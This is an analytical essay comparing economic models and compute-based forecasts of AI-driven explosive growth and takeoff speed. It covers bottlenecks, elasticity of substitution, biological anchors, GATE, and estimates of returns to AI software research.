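At σ = 0.5, total output can at most double, however much work machines do, and growth slows long before that limit. If the output of the machine task rises by 10% a year, total output initially grows by about 5% a year. After 24 years, the machine task's output is ten times as large, but the task accounts for only an eleventh of costs, and total output grows by less than 1% a year. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Spending shifts towards the activities that improve slowly, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

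The effect also explains how growth could stay steady through centuries of automation. Machines took over more tasks, but the tasks they already did became cheap and made up a smaller share of the economy. In Aghion and his co-authors' model, these two forces can offset each other.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing can readily replace other inputs. He reasoned that if it can, its falling price should make it a growing share of the economy, and growth should speed up. He checked whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether the shares of income going to capital, and to information capital in particular, were rising. Most of his tests were negative. Where a trend did point towards a singularity, it was so slow that he thought the economy might take about a century to get there.

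More recent data fit this conclusion. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more abundant. One would expect this decline if σ is below 1. But these tests only measure how well computers substituted for other inputs when people still had to do most of the thinking. A machine that can take over the remaining tasks could change the trend without any earlier sign in the income shares.

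### Can partial automation still be explosive?

Output can grow very fast before it reaches a ceiling. In Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, and the resources they used move to the other 10%. If σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, partly because the automated tasks are no longer bottlenecks and partly because each remaining task gets ten times as many resources. If the change takes less than about 17 years, growth averages more than 30% a year over that period, even if output then stops growing.

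The hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited machine work, and Erdil and Besiroglu point out that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. It also assumes that workers can move freely between tasks. They considered this the weakest of their three arguments, and went on to weigh nine objections to explosive growth:

| Objection | Main reply | Would it block explosive growth? |
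|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains make lasting worldwide limits hard to keep | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about a thousandfold, and built-up land almost a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
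| Statistics miss the gains | Past errors in measuring output were small | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than estimated | More AI workers might be enough | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods | Large gains remain even if they do | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are far away | Very unlikely |

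The reply about slow automation is the most interesting because it follows from the bottlenecks. If σ is below 1 and AI takes over 1% of tasks every year, growth is modest at first and becomes extremely fast as the last bottlenecks disappear. Slow growth during the first decades of automation would therefore be poor evidence against a later explosion. But the argument works only if AI eventually automates practically every task.

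Erdil and Besiroglu's other replies are weaker. They answer the objection about regulation by citing England's attempts to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad. Smugglers evaded the bans, and England repealed them in the 1840s. But most of the places that wanted the machines had no reason to fear them, whereas governments might fear AI. Erdil and Besiroglu also show that energy and land leave room for growth, but they say little about how quickly anyone could build the power stations.

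If each of nine obstacles had a 10% chance of blocking an explosion and they were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are far from independent, since several depend on the same low value of σ, and very capable AI would make many bottlenecks easier to overcome at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. These probabilities are judgements about several models, not statistical estimates.

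Their case is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ. They use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour, and treat one third as a pessimistic value. If σ is one third and people keep a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest multiplies output by only eight. That increase would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years.

### Two models from 2026

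Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, slightly below Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic value. They cite a review of many estimates in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour averages 0.3, and newer studies that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. They regard such figures as upper limits on σ because firms can respond to cheaper capital by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

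Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the US economy, output would rise by only 18%. At σ = 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and at σ = 0.75 it would more than triple. The 18% also depends on nobody changing jobs. If all the resources that used to do this work could move to the remaining tasks without losing productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give a 78% rise. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their full model, so the 18% shouldn't be read as their forecast.

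In the full model, automation responds to technological progress. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, firms switch tasks to machines when that becomes cheaper, and the larger output pays for more research. To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had already automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

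They infer from this and official productivity data that machines' productivity at their tasks improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. They also calculate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have been lost if firms had never automated another task. These results depend heavily on the language model's judgements. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the lower limit of 3.6 points falls to 0.1.

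Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume the share of such tasks, trying 3%, zero, and a negative value that guarantees full automation. In the slower future, growth is almost identical in all three cases for 75 years. In the long run, however, growth explodes with full automation. If 3% of tasks stay human, it falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

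For the middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, they measure the strength of the feedback with a single number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer calibration and 0.95 in the other, which is close enough to 1 that growth would eventually reach 19% a year. In their approximate formula, raising the initial rate of automation from 1.7% to 1.8% of the remaining tasks a year would raise the second figure above 1. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is therefore more robust than the prediction that no explosion follows.

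Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors that help each other. Better software and better chips make AI researchers more productive in every sector where they work. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

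A simplified version with two sectors, software and chips, shows how 5% can matter. Let λ/β be 0.8 for software, which is too low for an explosion in software alone, and 5 for chips, as in the record above. If AI does all software research and 5% of chip research, and σ is 1, the strength of the combined loop is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.05, which is just enough for an explosion. Chip research contributes this much because new ideas in it have become harder to find only slowly. With σ at 0.3, the 5% would soon contribute almost nothing, because people would still have to do the other 95%.

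This is a stronger claim about research than Trammell and Korinek made in their review of growth models. They found that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. The difference comes partly from the links between sectors and partly from the 5%, since Davidson and colleagues don't treat software research in isolation.

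Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between such forecasts largely to the weight economists give to weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. That is true of the wider debate, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between these two models. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone. Both models also include ideas that get harder to find and feedback from output to research.

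The two models differ first in how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti derive the pace from the historical improvement of machines, with about 1.7% or 4% of the remaining tasks automated each year at first. Davidson and colleagues assume at the start that AI already does all software research. Their six years begin at that point, whereas Jones and Tonetti's four decades begin in the 2020s. If AI took until the 2050s to automate software research fully, the two dates would hardly conflict.

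The second disagreement is about whether research can be automated before the rest of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the inputs to research are ordinary goods and services, so a single process automates research and everything else. The model therefore cannot represent an AI that could do all the work of a software laboratory but none of the work of a kindergarten. Davidson and colleagues treat software research as a separate sector, which AI can automate first. Their result depends on this separation and on the assumption that faster progress in software can speed up the other sectors.

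Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, concentrates on the first disagreement. It reports that growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, higher than in their March draft, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than they allow. Settling that dispute requires evidence of how quickly AI is taking over the tasks that people still do, especially in research. The value of σ doesn't provide that evidence, and neither do seventy years of productivity statistics or a simulation that begins with full automation.

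## How do compute-based projections reach a date and a speed?

A growth model can trace what follows once AI does most research, but forecasters have to estimate separately when that will happen. Since 2020, the most influential attempts have based this estimate on computing power. Forecasters guess how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, project how much developers will be able to afford, and find the year in which developers can afford enough. To estimate the speed of takeoff, they do this for two AI systems, one that can do part of the world's work and one that can do all of it, and measure the time between them.

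### How much computation would be enough?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020). By transformative AI she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so there was no record of what one costs. Cotra used quantities from biology instead, which she called anchors:

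| Anchor | What training is assumed to cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
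| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems computed on the way to humans | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in about 30 years. By 2020, OpenAI had used more than 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, a language model that was nowhere near transformative. Cotra raised this anchor to allow for machines learning less efficiently than people, and still gave it the lowest weight.

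For the neural-network anchors, Cotra estimated the computation needed for training by multiplying three numbers: the computation needed to run the network for one second, the number of examples it must learn from, and the number of seconds each example lasts. All else being equal, training an AI on day-long tasks takes 86,400 times as much computation as training it on one-second tasks. Cotra could not determine by experiment how long the tasks would have to be, so she divided her probability among a range of lengths.

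Each anchor is a probability distribution covering many powers of ten, and Cotra combined them using the weights, which add up to 90%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective, points out that the strangest anchors, the highest and lowest, cancel each other out. Keeping only the brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days barely changes the forecast.

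### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford in each future year. She assumed three trends:

- The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it hits 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

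After 2025, these trends multiply the affordable effective compute by about 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.30, or 2.4, each year.

A rough version of the calculation shows where her date came from. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 to the goal at about twelve factors of ten. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 cost $10 million, spending grows a hundredfold by 2025, and cheaper chips and better algorithms add another factor of 15. Together, these gains cover just over three of the twelve factors. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the rest would take 23 years, plus a few more because spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s. The result is a date of about 2050.

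Cotra calculated a probability for each year, equal to the share of the combined distribution that fell within the compute developers could afford by then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050, and Astral Codex Ten gives it as 2053. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now required less of the AI, reasoning that one able to automate AI research would soon supply whatever capabilities were still missing.

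The original probabilities were also too confident. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that Cotra entered core variables such as the halving time of compute prices as single values instead of distributions. Her model therefore included wide uncertainty about how much compute was required but almost none about how quickly available compute would reach that level. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

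### Does the brain bear on the question?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI needs. That amount depends on how the AI works, and he expected its builders to use methods nobody had found yet. Such a discovery wouldn't show up as a steady gain in algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten compares such a discovery to the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

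The method's track record is ambiguous. In 1988, Moravec used the computing power of the brain to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good. But with Cotra's forecast included, the method has produced dates up to 40 years apart, so it wouldn't be very impressive if one of them turned out to be right.

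Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. He had argued in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, that developers will probably reach even some of the more extreme requirements this century. This is a good reply to someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who thought Cotra's date was too late.

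The projected date isn't very sensitive to the anchors, which are estimates of how much compute is required. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only 5.4 years. If it grows tenfold a year, the same error moves the date by three years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it affects every year of the projection.

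Events since 2020 have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten, progress has come largely from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed, and no new paradigm has overturned the calculation. But Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find something better first. His reasoning led to an earlier date than Cotra's, and the earlier date now looks right.

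### What Davidson added

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to its own development until it is finished. Davidson dropped this assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model has a loop:

1. An AI that can do every cognitive task requires a certain amount of effective compute to train. Davidson's central guess was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020.
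2. An AI that can do only 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value, requires less. His central guess was about 10,000 times less.
3. As training runs grow from the lower level to the higher one, AI takes over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy.
4. Research then produces better algorithms and chips, following Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find. A larger economy and more eager investors also increase spending on AI.
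5. All this makes larger training runs possible, and AI takes over still more tasks.

Davidson measured takeoff from the 20% level to the 100% level. He gave about a 50% chance that it would take less than three years, a 25% chance that it would take less than one, and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

The time depends on the size of the gap and the speed at which developers cross it. Without any feedback, it would be as follows:

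| Gap in effective compute | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected growth of roughly 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. Effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year on average to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. At the growth rate Davidson expected, much of the increase therefore has to come from automation and rising investment.

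The gap is the most important input for the speed of takeoff. Raising it from 10,000 to a million makes every time in the table 50% longer. The training requirement mainly affects the date, but it also affects speed somewhat. If the requirement is very high, companies may already be spending as much as they can before takeoff begins, which leaves less room to increase spending during takeoff.

Unfortunately, data are scarcest for exactly these two inputs:

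| Input | Main basis | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Price records | Date and speed |
| Future spending | Judgement, starting from past budgets | Date and speed |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Studies of a few tasks, adjusted by judgement | Date and speed |
| Returns to research | Past research effort and progress | Speed |
| Training requirement | Comparisons with the brain, weighted by judgement | Date |
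| Gap between 20% and 100% | Judgement | Speed |
| How far unfinished tasks hold back the rest | Judgement, with some economic evidence | Speed |

So this is a calibrated model, and its three-year figure is a judgement about the gap that has passed through some data on growth.

Adding the self-improvement loop also brought the projected date forward by about a decade. Astral Codex Ten describes a shift in the median from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives Davidson's date as 2040. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures, for 2020 to 2025, into Davidson's model, it gave 2030, roughly another decade earlier.

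### How GATE chooses the spending

Cotra and Davidson largely assumed how much people would spend on AI. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead calculates how much would be worth spending. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to maximize consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. The planner's decisions connect the model's three parts.

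One part of the model converts money into effective compute. A chip that costs $30,000 and performs 10^15 operations a second provides about 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. Better software immediately improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only chips bought from then on. The model uses Jones's equation for research on both, up to a physical limit. It also assumes that buying a lot of hardware in a short time raises the price.

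The next part turns effective compute into automated tasks. The planner can use effective compute to train a more capable AI, run more copies, or let an existing AI work longer on each problem. In one of the paper's examples, an AI trained with 10^30 operations can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run of 10^31 if it gets a hundred times the usual computation to work with. Extra computation at run time can replace training only within limits, so the planner has to train a larger model for a hard enough task.

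The last part of GATE is a standard model of the economy, in which automating tasks raises output and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Cotra's forecast ends when transformative AI becomes affordable, whereas GATE also models how partial automation affects growth and how that growth funds further automation.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once that share reaches somewhere between 50% and 70%. The default elasticity of substitution works out at about 0.6, so human tasks limit the gains from automating the rest, though less than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

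Potlogea and Ho also tested three optional assumptions that slow growth. In one, developers capture only part of the value of their research. In another, investors don't know whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three included, growth at 40% automation is still 12% a year, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

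This is less robust than it looks. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if 30% of tasks became free and σ were 0.6, output would rise about 2.4-fold and then stop rising, which amounts to only about five years of 20% growth. Growth can continue at that rate only if automation keeps advancing quickly, which is possible in GATE because the planner invests enormous sums.

The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. With the first two brakes on, the share only falls from 24% to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but admit that investors may be considering something the model leaves out. That seems more likely to me than a fiftyfold mistake by nearly everyone with money, because by default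 the planner knows in advance how much computation full automation requires, and no real investor does.

 

Epoch AI tells users to treat GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, and to rely on the model for broad patterns because its specific numbers are much less reliable. Potlogea and Ho call the default result of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". When it announced the model, Epoch AI also warned that GATE lets AI replace people in every task without robots, although much of that work would need them.

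GATE also leaves out some reasons for faster growth. It has no technological progress outside AI, and it practically rules out a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho explain that in the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% in the same year. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether AI research could advance much faster than the rest of the economy.

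### How the growth rates held up

In Crox's comparison, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson's early assumptions were close on spending and the price of computation but too low on algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0.

The low estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error in the date. At a steady 3.6-fold growth a year, a trillion-fold increase takes 22 years. Changing only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year, shortens that to 13 years, and correcting everything else as well shortens it to 12.

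Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal they can't measure directly. Later research suggested the opposite, finding faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

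The true rate is still hard to estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models that the same developer had trained in the same way but with different amounts of computation, which shows how much capability computation adds by itself. They attributed any further improvement at the frontier to algorithms, a term that here includes better data.

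Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a plausible range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. The range is so wide because only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The data from two families imply gains of four- and fivefold a year, and the data from the third imply twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

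They also had to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one, but they lacked the data to test this. If the assumption is false, a better algorithm is not equivalent to a fixed multiple of computation at every scale. That is a problem for every model that calculates effective compute by multiplying the amount of computation by algorithmic efficiency.

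The growth rate may not have stayed constant either. On the same scale, Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed figures that companies normally keep secret. He reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability.

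That amount is a modest increase over GPT-3, which used somewhat more than 10^23 operations in 2020. Growth from exactly 10^23 to 10^26 in 2026 would be a factor of 3.2 a year, so the true factor is lower. These models therefore reached the frontier with less computation than Epoch AI's 3.6-fold trend would imply. The largest ones may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

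*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as training. So although Cotra was nearly right about developers' budgets, her method of inferring the size of a developer's largest training run from its budget has become unreliable.

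Kaplan's conclusion is somewhat stronger than the outside evidence supports. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms alone would raise it by about 0.3, or just over half. The uncertainty range for the algorithms figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so he could well be right. Anthropic knows its own training runs far better than any outsider, but it can't see its competitors' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

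The size of a training run is also a poor way to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute remains an important basis for AI research. He also expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If so, the speed of takeoff depends less on chip prices and budgets than Cotra's method assumed, and much more on how quickly better algorithms become harder to find.

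## How are the returns to AI research measured?

Better algorithms get harder to find, but if AI systems do the searching, each improvement also lets the same chips run more AI systems. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, r. Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work because they already face the same rising difficulty and have records of it. Estimates range from about 0.3 to 4. Much of the disagreement comes from corrections based on researchers' judgement and from how much they attributed to computing power.

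### Why the threshold is 1

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do all the research, L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs them. Ord substitutes this into the equation:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and the equation has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

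Eth and Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
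| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Papers needed, if each doubling needs three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 | 0.63 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | |
| Papers needed, if each doubling needs 50% more | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.71 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | |

In the second case, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the equation reaches infinity. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

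Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves 32-fold in about 300 days. With r at 3, the equation reaches infinity after 81 days. Both results assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.3 and r is still 3, reaching infinity takes 232 days. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

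### Reading r from the past

When research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate, because the extra research then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so r is 2. This ratio doesn't depend on who the researchers are, so a value from human research also applies to AI research if an AI researcher contributes as much as a human one and ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

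The ratio is reliable only when growth has been steady. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, to show how badly it can fail. They converted 255 observations of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes.

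Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which makes the ratio 2.4. Erdil and his co-authors then fitted Jones's equation to the whole record. They allowed for random shocks and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two methods used the same data, but the first put r well above the threshold and the second somewhat below it.

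The fitted value is more credible because r depends on cumulative research, which grows faster than the yearly amount in a young project. Even if the yearly amount stays constant, the total doubles in the second year, and a ratio that uses yearly input misses that growth. But 0.83 is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the chess data cannot rule out an r above the threshold. The data also provide little information about the effect of adding researchers, because Fishtest counts experiments. If a thousand AI researchers joined the project and the number of tests stayed the same, we couldn't use this estimate to predict how much faster Stockfish would improve.

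For four other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only an average rate of progress, not a detailed record. They measured research input as the number of people who had published on the subject, taken from the OpenAlex database.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
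| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1. That estimate rests on thin evidence. Its two-year doubling time is based on the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and a sentence in another paper's abstract claiming that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware.

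Because there is only one growth rate per field, the result also depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Erdil and his co-authors started from a very broad distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. One observation narrowed this a great deal, but it couldn't show whether Jones's equation fits the field, and the ranges in the table depend on how well it does.

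### How 1.4 became 1.2

Later forecasts rely most on the computer vision estimate, rounded to 1.4. It describes how fast people reduced the compute needed to train image-recognition systems. Forecasters need to know how fast AI would improve AI on fixed hardware, so they adjust the estimate to account for the difference.

Eth and Davidson thought that techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, might double r, and that the new abilities of better AI might double it again. These adjustments raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made the past gains while their computing power was growing rapidly, whereas it would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

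As a broader check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Together, these rates make r about 4. Eth and Davidson rightly distrust this figure, since most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

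Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Cheaper training also allows more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Techniques applied after training add further gains | 4 |
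| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers can no longer make easy discoveries at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns will have fallen by the time AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the measured one only because a nearly threefold increase and a more than threefold reduction almost cancel. Some steps have evidence behind them, but the factor of 1.45 is a guess. For the doubling, Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5.

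They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three on either side of a median of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. This choice alone gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, which they round to 60%. With the same width, the chance would be 40% for a median of 0.8 and 74% for a median of 1.7. Skipping the last adjustment in the table is enough to produce the 74% figure.

### From r to a forecast

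A forecast also needs a starting speed and a stopping point. Davidson and Houlden imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assumed software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

Part of the evidence for this range is a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, they guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and Davidson and Houlden convert the average guess to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden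 chose a lower median to be cautious, since weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. They reasoned that the first AI able to take over the research might need 10^28 operations of training, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That leaves around four factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as a person, and they allowed for two to six. They guessed that another four to ten lie beyond human efficiency, since people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and have brains that must fit inside a skull. They call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

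In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows. Before that, progress accelerates gently. With the median assumptions, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump.

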